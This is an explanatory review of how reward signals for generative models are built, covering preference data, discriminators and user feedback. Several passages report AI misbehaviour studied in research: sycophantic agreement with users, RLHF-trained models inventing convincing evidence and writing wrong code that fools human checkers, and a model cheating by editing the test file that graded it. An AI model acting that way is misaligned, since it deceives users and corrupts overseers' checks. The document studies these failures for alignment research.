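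Newer work revises the idea that raters generally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to record whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response supported it in 41,783 interactions from three datasets. The grader's verdicts matched human labels in roughly 92% of about 400 test cases. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more supportive response was preferred, minus the share in which the less supportive one was preferred.

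| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophantic, so part of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is a preference for correct answers. Still, rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right may teach it to agree with users in general. The worst result, on invalid moral claims, came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers. In Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was slightly reversed. That dataset's instructions and its raters' five countries matter more here than whether the raters were paid or volunteers.

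Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the task itself may explain part of the contrast, since a Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favourite while a Community Alignment rater may think more about values.

One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to check how a dataset treats valid and invalid claims, then reweight it before training, but the researchers who proposed this did not test it. Replacing people with an AI judge would not necessarily help. When the researchers trained a small model with judging criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that downplayed them. Adding a profile of the user just before a question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 finished models. Sycophancy can therefore arise even when raters make no errors.

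### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, investigated whether training makes this problem worse. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In a programming task, another model wrote code, and they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

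People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. The 35 freelancers in the reading task had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 students in the programming task had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Training raised their approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the outputs' correctness. The next table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs as correct.

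| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' effort did not fall after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

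Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused these results. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward models did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The code also cut short about a third of the prompts in the programming task, a milder version of the same problem.

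The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so the shortened passages cannot be the only cause of that pattern. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two setups.

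Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that hiding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters who have no time to check long documents. This reasonably describes some annotation work, but a developer can avoid both problems. The human results remain good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that a well-run training process will produce them.

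Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results don't show whether more checking time would help. Better information clearly helped in the critics' experiment, although the judge there was a reward model rather than a person. To estimate what perfect checking could achieve, Sharma's group took the hardest misconceptions and selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to deceive. The selected answer was still sycophantic in about 75% of cases when Claude 2's reward model chose it, and in about 25% when the judge always preferred a truthful answer, because the model had sometimes produced no truthful answer to choose.

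### Who the raters are

Choosing different raters can change a reward model even if all of them work carefully. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of another prefer answer A to answer B. If 90% of raters come from the first group and 10% from the second, they would choose A 75% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.10. With an even split, they would choose A 55% of the time, and the gap would shrink to 0.20.

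The PRISM dataset links judgments to the people who made them. Participants described their values, background and how they wanted AI to behave, then rated replies in conversations with several models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the sample as more diverse than those behind some earlier feedback datasets. The sample includes groups from the UK and the US that match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. But all 1,500 participants came through Prolific, an online research platform, so people who do not take part in online studies are missing.

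According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), PRISM showed that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. The review also cites a 2026 experiment in which changing any of three things changed the trained model's behaviour: the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale or the treatment of disagreement. It cites earlier evidence that majority voting can underrepresent some social groups.

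In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to compare people directly. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which helps separate a person's lasting preferences from occasional mistakes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, also points out that models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt. If all the answers reflect the same values, raters with other values cannot express them. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately different answers and found that this made diverse preferences easier to learn.

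Even after recruiting a broader pool of raters, a developer still has to decide how much weight each group should get. The developer could give every rater one vote, protect the least satisfied group or train different models for different people. Choosing among these options is a question of values, though better data can show the drawbacks of each.

### Raters who use language models

Some paid workers may use language models to produce their judgments. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for generated text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is now old and comes from a writing task that was easy to hand over to a chatbot, so it cannot be applied directly to workers who choose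 between two answers, or to experts whom a vendor has screened.

Workers have a financial reason to use a language model for their tasks, since finishing faster raises their hourly income. This may not lower the quality of simple labels. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at classifying tweets and news articles. But a developer who paid for human preferences would get the model's preferences instead.

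Hidden use of models also weakens majority voting, the main remedy for careless mistakes. If a third of raters consulted a model, at least two of the three raters would have done so on about 26% of items. If 46% of raters did, that would happen on 44% of items. When those raters use the same model, they can repeat one error instead of correcting it, and their high agreement will look like good work. Keystroke records can reveal pasted text, but a rater who reads a chatbot's verdict on another device and clicks the same answer leaves little trace.

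## Discriminators that learn from examples instead of ratings

Paid judgments cost money and reflect the raters' biases. A developer can instead use existing good work to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes that work from the model's outputs. The model earns more reward when the discriminator is more likely to mistake its outputs for that work.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

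A developer who wants a model to write more like a particular group of writers can collect their texts, have the model write about the same subjects, and train a classifier on equal numbers of both, labelled 1 for human and 0 for generated. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy that developers use for thumbs-up data. For a text x, the classifier outputs D(x), the estimated probability that a person wrote it. Reinforcement learning then makes texts with a high D more likely. The model's writing changes as it trains, so the developer has to keep generating new texts and retraining the classifier on them.

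If the classifier is as good as it can be, its output has a precise meaning. Call the probability that the authors write a given text p_human(x), and the probability that the model writes it p_model(x). Minimising the loss means choosing D to maximise

p_human(x) log D(x) + p_model(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives p_human/D = p_model/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_model(x))

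When D is divided by 1 − D, the shared denominator cancels. This leaves the ratio of the two probabilities, and its logarithm can serve as the reward:

log[D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log[p_human(x) / p_model(x)]

If a phrase appears in 1% of human texts and 9% of the model's, and the classifier relies on nothing else, a text containing the phrase gets D = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1 and a reward of log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A text without it gets a reward of 0.08, so the model learns to use the phrase less. Once the phrase appears in only 1% of the model's texts, a retrained classifier gives D = 0.5 and a reward of zero. If the rate falls to 0.5%, retraining raises the reward to +0.69, and the model learns to use the phrase more. Without retraining, the reward would stay at −2.2 and the phrase could disappear.

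This reward, averaged over the model's own texts, equals the negative of the KL divergence between the model and the human authors. It pulls the model towards the examples, whereas the drift penalty in RLHF pulls it towards its starting point.

The reward depends only on how often people and the model produce something. It would be the same whether the overused phrase was a cliché or the correct technical term. Suppose 20% of the human texts contain a certain factual error but only 5% of the model's do. D is then 0.8 for texts with the error, their reward is +1.4, and training makes the model repeat the error more often.

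### From adversarial networks to language models

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this contest between two models in 2014 as generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network, the generator, turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish that image from real ones. Because an image consists of continuous values, the discriminator's gradients indicate how the generator should adjust each pixel. This does not work directly for text because gradients cannot pass through the choice of a token. Researchers therefore train text generators with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

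In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to sequences of decisions. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, an agent earns rewards when a discriminator cannot tell its behaviour from an expert's. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), Wu, Brade and colleagues write that adversarial methods improved image, audio and text generation between 2014 and 2020 but mostly fell out of favour after large language models arrived.

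Self-play fine-tuning, a 2024 method, keeps the adversarial training but drops the separate classifier. It uses a loss like that of direct preference optimisation. In each pair, a person wrote the chosen answer, and the previous version of the model generated the rejected one. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, training on these pairs no longer improves it.

Discriminators are also closely related to reward models trained on comparisons. In *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (Novack, Evans and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator receives a real and a generated recording for the same prompt and learns to score the two differently. The researchers point out that this amounts to fitting a preference model in which the real recording is always preferred. Unlike in paid annotation, nobody has listened to the two recordings and decided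 which is better.

### GAN-RM: 500 images in place of a million choices

In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built GAN-RM, a reward model for image generators. They took 500 images from JourneyDB, a dataset of pictures made with Midjourney, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from 500 outputs of the model they wanted to improve. The classifier is a small network on top of the image encoder from CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with text. This earlier training helps explain why so few examples were enough.

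The researchers then used the classifier to enlarge its own training set. They scored more of the generator's outputs and added the lowest-scoring ones as generated examples. They gave the highest-scoring ones partial labels, with the r-th best image labelled e^(−αr), where α sets how fast the label falls with rank.

GAN-RM scored ten generated images for each prompt, and the scores were used in three ways. The simplest was to keep the best image, which requires no further training of the generator. The second was to fine-tune the generator on the best images. The third was to use the best and worst images as a pair for direct preference optimisation. This last process was repeated for three rounds, with GAN-RM retrained on the latest outputs each time.

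They mainly compared their method with DiffusionDPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to a million human choices between images. They tested both methods on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the widely used 1.5 and the newer SDXL. In the table, FID measures how far a set of images is from JourneyDB, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other rows. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS predict human preferences, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

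| Measure | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, DiffusionDPO | SD 1.5, GAN-RM | SDXL, original | SDXL, DiffusionDPO | SDXL, GAN-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 72.06 | 68.15 | 63.61 | 62.83 | 63.24 | 61.95 |
| ImageReward | −0.040 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.790 | 1.033 | 0.893 |
| PickScore | 19.460 | 19.869 | 20.032 | 21.235 | 21.628 | 21.305 |
| HPS | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.293 | 0.301 | 0.296 |
| CLIPScore | 0.698 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.744 | 0.765 | 0.753 |

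On SD 1.5, GAN-RM equalled or beat DiffusionDPO on every measure. On SDXL, it improved on the original model but did worse than DiffusionDPO on everything except FID. The FID result is weak evidence, because the 500 examples came from the same dataset that defines the FID score. PickScore may similarly favour DiffusionDPO, since both learned from the same collection of human choices. The gains on SDXL may have been smaller because its images were already closer to the examples, leaving the classifier less to correct.

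The study's evaluation also needed human judgments, because three of the five measures are models trained on people's preferences. In a direct test, 14 volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the trained SD 1.5 to the original 74.4% of the time. They did not compare GAN-RM with DiffusionDPO.

A few hundred examples were enough for image quality but not for every purpose. To make images safer, the researchers used 15,690 safe pictures and the same number of unsafe prompts. The rate of inappropriate images fell from 42% to 18% for SD 1.5 and from 51% to 17% for SDXL. Liu and colleagues write that quality held up, but for SD 1.5 the match with the prompt dropped from 0.698 to 0.591 and FID worsened from 110 to 118. A safer image will inevitably match the prompt less well when the prompt asks for something unsafe.

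They also trained GAN-RM on 500 professional video clips. The generator's score on VBench, a set of video quality tests, rose from 80.44 to 81.38. An earlier method that relied on many specialised vision models had reached 81.93.

### Rewarding resemblance only in correct answers

A discriminator is most useful where another check can establish whether the answer is right. Tests can show that code works, for example, but not that it is pleasant to read. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two signals in a method called VARL, with the reward

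R = c × D

where c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate that the answer is one of the examples. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks.

The log ratio from earlier would not work in this formula, because a correct answer with the overused phrase would get −2.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. The log ratio can also grow without limit, which makes training noisy. D itself always lies between 0 and 1, so the correct answer with the phrase gets 0.1, still more than a wrong one. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely the correct answers match the examples, which reaches its maximum of one half when the match is perfect.

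Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. They compared it with imitation of the examples, with reinforcement learning on the check alone, and with training on the discriminator alone.

The first task was repairing faulty Python programs from programming competitions. The team trained on 22,000 examples with human-written fixes and evaluated the results on 500 more. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone reached a similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VARL's changes were about as small as the human ones. The discriminator alone also produced small changes but did not improve accuracy, because it could learn from the examples what a human fix looks like but not whether a fix works.

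For the second task, writing stories, the examples were 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit. No computer can verify a story, so an AI judge compared each one with a human story, and the model's version passed if it won. According to a different, stronger judge, VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone raised it slightly more but narrowed the model's style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL kept the mix of styles much closer to that of human stories. Because AI models both judged the quality and labelled the styles, the experiment does not show whether readers would prefer the results.

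The third task tested for reward hacking, which here meant raising the score without solving the problem. A model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could cheat by editing the test. When trained on the test result alone, it cheated almost constantly. The usual KL penalty did not help, as the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every strength tried. VARL cut the rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

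Cheating briefly increased early in VARL's training and then fell sharply. The researchers suggest that the discriminator began to recognise cheating as typical of the model. The formula for D shows how this could happen. Another AI model had written the examples, and 10% of them contained cheating. If half of the trained model's passing answers involved cheating, an ideal discriminator would give the cheating answers D = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and the honest ones 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. By the same formula, the pressure against cheating would disappear once cheating fell to 10% of passing answers. The observed rate fell below 10%, but a developer could not count on that if bad behaviour were common in the examples.

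Multiplying the two rewards mattered in this task because when the researchers added them, a cheating answer still earned a full point for passing the test. On the programming task, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

### Correcting other rewards

Discriminators can also help correct reward models trained on comparisons. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models often gave low scores to good reference images, which let a generator earn higher scores with oversaturated colours and similar tricks. The paper's method, Adv-GRPO, tracks the average scores of generated and reference images. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the reward model to distinguish the two groups. Human evaluators preferred its images in 70.0% of comparisons with those from a method that left the same reward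 model unchanged. *AdvDMD* (2026) builds on this work by using a discriminator to reward image generators that need only a few steps. The discriminator scores the intermediate images as well as the final one.

Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem in music. Their model plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. When they rewarded it only for harmony, it learned to repeat a few safe chords, and a KL penalty alone was not enough to prevent this. They then added a discriminator that compared its chords with those in a collection of songs, so repetitive playing earned a low score for realism. In simulations and in a study with 12 expert musicians, the new version played more varied chords, fitted the melody better and adapted faster.

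### Examples, computation and unstable training

Examples are cheap when they already exist. The stories and repaired programs in the VARL experiments came from public datasets, and GAN-RM needed only 500 images. Commissioning new examples would cost more. If each of 22,000 program repairs took half an hour at the average AI trainer's $31 an hour, the wages would come to $341,000. The same amount would pay for about 220,000 comparisons at three minutes each.

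Learning from examples replaces part of the cost of labour with the cost of computation. For SD 1.5, GAN-RM used four graphics processors for 24 hours to generate and score images, and for another two hours to train the generator. SDXL took 36 hours on four processors of a more powerful type. The discriminator can also be large. In VARL, it starts as a copy of the language model it trains, so the developer has to run and update two models of the same size.

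The two models also have to learn at compatible speeds. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it gives every output a D close to zero, and the reward no longer separates the generator's better outputs from its worse ones. Each update to the discriminator also changes the reward that the generator is trained to increase. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for 20 steps before updating the generator, then updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%. Half of the generated examples used to train it came from recent outputs and half from the whole history of training, so that it would still detect old faults. Wu and colleagues likewise froze their discriminator until the generator's average reward passed a threshold. In Damani's experiments, such measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

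### How resemblance goes wrong

The choice of examples replaces the choice of raters as a source of bias. The Reddit stories had high scores from readers of one forum, so a model trained to resemble them inherits those readers' taste. Other discriminators learn from the output of image generators. GAN-RM used pictures from Midjourney, and Adv-GRPO used eight images per prompt from Qwen-Image. This is a reasonable way to copy the strengths of a better model, but the discriminator will reward that model's habits as readily as its quality, and the resulting scores don't measure whether people like either.

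Discriminators also learn whatever separates the two groups most easily. When Damani and colleagues showed theirs the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and their quality reward fell. To avoid this, the researchers had an AI model describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences, and gave the discriminator only the description. Training became more stable, but the prompt for those descriptions now determined which qualities counted, because the discriminator could not correct a fault that the description left out.

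The effect on variety depends on how well the discriminator adapts as the generator changes. An output that the generator repeats too often becomes easy to recognise, so a regularly retrained discriminator penalises repetition, as it did with the ominous stories and the safe chords. If the discriminator stops detecting old faults, the generator can cycle from one overused output to another. Matching the examples also cannot produce more variety than the examples contain.

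An output can resemble good work and still be wrong for the request, such as a convincing recording of rain when the user asked for a passing sports car. Novack and colleagues found that adversarial training alone made their audio generator follow prompts less closely than distillation, in which a faster model learns to reproduce a slower one's results. They therefore also trained the discriminator to distinguish recordings paired with the right prompt from those paired with the wrong one. Like the correctness check in VARL, this added a requirement beyond realism.

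### Adding a model of user reactions

Examples show what good work looks like, but not how a particular product's audience will respond. *Improving image generative models with human interactions* (Lampinen, So and colleagues, 2017) proposed combining a discriminator with a second model that predicts those responses. The researchers, at Google Brain, imagined a generator of background images for web pages. Users might rate the images, click, share a page or stay on it longer, and the developer would summarise this behaviour as a positive interaction rate between 0 and 1.

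The process has four steps. A GAN first learns to generate landscapes. The developer then shows a batch of its images to users and records the interaction rate for each. A separate network learns to predict the rate from the image. Finally, the developer trains the generator further to increase

log P(the discriminator classifies the image as real) + w × predicted interaction rate

where w sets the weight of user reactions. The discriminator continues to learn during this stage, but the prediction network stays fixed. If it changed too, its predictions could drift, because no new user data would be available to correct them.

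The researchers simulated all user reactions with formulas that measured, for example, how red an image was or how strongly it activated certain parts of an image-recognition network. They assumed that they could show 1,000 images 1,000 times each, and added the random noise expected from that many views. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would typically be off by about one percentage point. Collecting this dataset from real users would require a million views.

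The generator improved on most of the simulated objectives. The gains were largest for simple ones, such as making images bluer, and shrank as the objectives became more complex. For some of the harder ones, the researchers could not tell whether the images had become better "or just more adversarial", that is, whether they exploited quirks of the recognition network without looking any different to a person. The images also became less varied, because the researchers had given predicted reactions a high weight. A second round with new simulated data brought smaller gains for simple features and often made results worse for the most complex ones.

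The experiments support the claim that 1,000 scored images can be enough to steer a generator towards a measurable target. Lampinen and colleagues also took the range of successful objectives as a reason for confidence that the system would work with real people, but the simulated reactions depended only on the image, whereas a real visitor may stay on a page because of the article.

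## What user behaviour records and what it leaves out

It costs developers almost nothing to record what users do, from rating a chatbot's reply to coming back the next day. The table lists eight such signals, ordered roughly from most to least deliberate.

| Signal | What it may show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply was good or bad | The user liked the message, whether or not it was true |
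| Written correction | The reply had a specific fault | The first request left something out |
| Regenerating | The reply was unsatisfactory | The user wanted several versions to choose from |
| Copying | The reply was useful | The user wanted to check it elsewhere |
| Rephrasing the request | The model misunderstood | The user's aim had changed |
| Continuing the chat | The user was interested | The task was unfinished, or the reply was provoking |
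| Long reading time | The reply held the user's attention | The reply was confusing, or the user had left the desk |
| Returning another day | The product is useful | Habit, or an employer's choice of software |

Ratings are the clearest signal but among the rarest. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give them, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied.

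The least deliberate signals, such as return visits, are plentiful but hard to trace to a particular reply. If a user receives 40 replies in a week and returns the following Monday, the return gives all 40 the same positive label, including any that were wrong. When a user regenerates a reply, the signal applies to that reply alone, and the user gets a second answer to the same prompt. The two answers resemble the pair in a paid comparison, except that the user may leave without indicating which was better.

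### Complaints and corrections in chat logs

A follow-up message can contain more detail than a rating. For example, a user who asks for a label on a chart's y-axis has pointed to a specific omission. Researchers often call such messages implicit feedback, although a user who complains outright is giving feedback deliberately.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena. They labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand, counting four kinds of negative feedback: rephrased requests, complaints, complaints with a correction, and requests for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive.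 Most of these conversations came from an earlier dataset of chats with known feedback, so the rate across all chats is probably lower.

When used to find feedback automatically, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also not a reliable sign of a good response, because users often praised a model for carrying out a request it should have refused. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

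For these reasons, Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the prompts, either from scratch or with the user's feedback, and trained two small models on 20,000 of these answers at a time. They also tried KTO, a training method that uses only whether feedback was positive or negative. The table shows the results with WildChat data on two tests that GPT-4 scored. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

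| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Positive and negative feedback, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with negative feedback, new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Same prompts, answers that used the feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

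The last two rows differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini saw the feedback. Using the feedback raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, by 20 points for Mistral. Random prompts worked best on WildBench. One possible reason is that WildBench requests are already precise, and training on feedback teaches a model to guess at what the user has not asked for. An earlier version of the study, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reports that the value of feedback depended largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

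In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better results from the same source. GPT-4 searched 148,715 WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in about 12.8%. It then summarised what each dissatisfied user wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The researchers paired the new answers, marked as chosen, with the originals, marked as rejected, which gave 20,281 pairs. They fine-tuned three small models on the chosen answers and then applied direct preference optimisation.

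On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, training on the user-based data raised Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on a comparable dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote and judged all the answers and no users took part, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain did not require user feedback. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher without user feedback (40.6%) than with it (39.4%). When the small models wrote their own training answers instead of learning from GPT-4's, the user-based data gave better results for all three.

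Both studies relied on AI judges. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such judges overlook the benefits of feedback. They started with strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B. But when a stronger model compared Gemini's two revisions, it more often preferred the one made without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge still picked it just 54.6% of the time.

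The same researchers found a similar pattern in 1,000 real conversations, but this evidence is weaker because their automatic check of whether a revision had solved the user's problem agreed poorly with human checks. Agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tested only revisions, so their results do not show that training on feedback improves a model's first answers. Biased judging may explain part of the WildBench losses, but scores from the same judge improved on MT-Bench.

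Some feedback is useful only for the person who gave it. When a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, the second request reflects that user's preference rather than a fault that matters to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as relevant to all users with the same question. The rest could still help a product adapt to one person. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) averaged the internal changes that a user's revision requests caused in a model and applied the average to new questions. The model's answers then matched users' preferences better, but all 40 users were simulated.

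Two other projects from 2026 report gains from users' real follow-up messages. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model that matched or beat conventional ones. Data from more users produced stronger reward models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no reward model and instead trains a language model towards the answer it would have given had it seen the user's next message.

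### Replies, mood and reading behaviour

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) looked at whether the user replied, how long the reply was and what mood it expressed. These clues are simpler than the content of complaints, which they ignored. Their data came from 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, and the bot's messages to them. They trained a classifier to predict each clue from the bot's message and the chat so far. The bot then drafted 20 messages, and they used the one the classifier scored highest.

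Crowd workers compared these messages with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for controversial or unfriendly content. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Clue that the classifier predicted | Lead over original bot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
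| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting messages that would get any reply did not improve the bot and made it more controversial, perhaps because provoked users answer back. Reply length predicted quality better, but selecting for longer replies also favoured unfriendly messages. Selecting for joyful replies worked well for both quality and behaviour, although Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also prevent serious conversations, for example about injustice. Of the leads in the table, only those for 20-word and joyful replies were statistically significant at the 5% level.

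Chang's group recorded how people read models' answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it. Either one model answered, or two answered side by side. Every tenth of a second, the website logged the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. Workers also stated which answers they preferred. After removing 24 of the 83 workers for poor data, the researchers had 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 people.

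A reward model given only the text correctly predicted workers' choices between two answers 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 53% of the time. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. Workers tended to read further into answers they liked. Mouse data was more informative than webcam data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

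The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of ten. Predictions from mouse data raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam data. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, but it used a different method, so the comparison does not show that mouse movements are better evidence than stated choices.

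Ordinary users may behave differently from the workers, who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before continuing. 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Even the best predictions were wrong more than a third of the time.

### What silence means

Most users give no rating, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of those 900 click thumbs-up, while 9% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives nine ratings of each kind, so a true approval rate of 90% looks like 50%. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the people who provide data differ from those who don't.

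Weighting each rating by the inverse of its response rate corrects the estimate. A thumbs-up stands for 1/0.01 = 100 satisfied users, and a thumbs-down for 1/0.09 = 11.1 dissatisfied ones. Nine of each represent 900 and 100 people, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 90%. In training, the developer would multiply each rating's loss by its weight.

The correction can go wrong in two ways. First, the developer may assume the wrong response rate. If they believe that 3% of dissatisfied users respond when 9% do, they will count the nine thumbs-down as 300 people and estimate approval at 75%. Second, large weights magnify random variation in the number of responses. When the average is nine thumbs-up, getting six or twelve would be unremarkable, but the estimate would then be 86% or 92%.

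The bigger problem is that developers usually do not know the response rates. To work out what share of satisfied users respond, they would need to know how many users are satisfied, which is what they are trying to find out. Three very different groups of users would produce the same 18 ratings:

| Satisfied users | Share who click up | Dissatisfied users | Share who click down | Ratings received |
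|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 100 | 9% | 9 up, 9 down |
| 500 | 1.8% | 500 | 1.8% | 9 up, 9 down |
| 100 | 9% | 900 | 1% | 9 up, 9 down |

A developer could distinguish these cases by surveying a random sample of users and getting nearly all of them to answer, but this would bring back the expense and interruption that passive signals avoid. Written feedback has the same bias. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. They report that users are twice as likely to write feedback when dissatisfied, and warn that their dataset may represent a minority of users.

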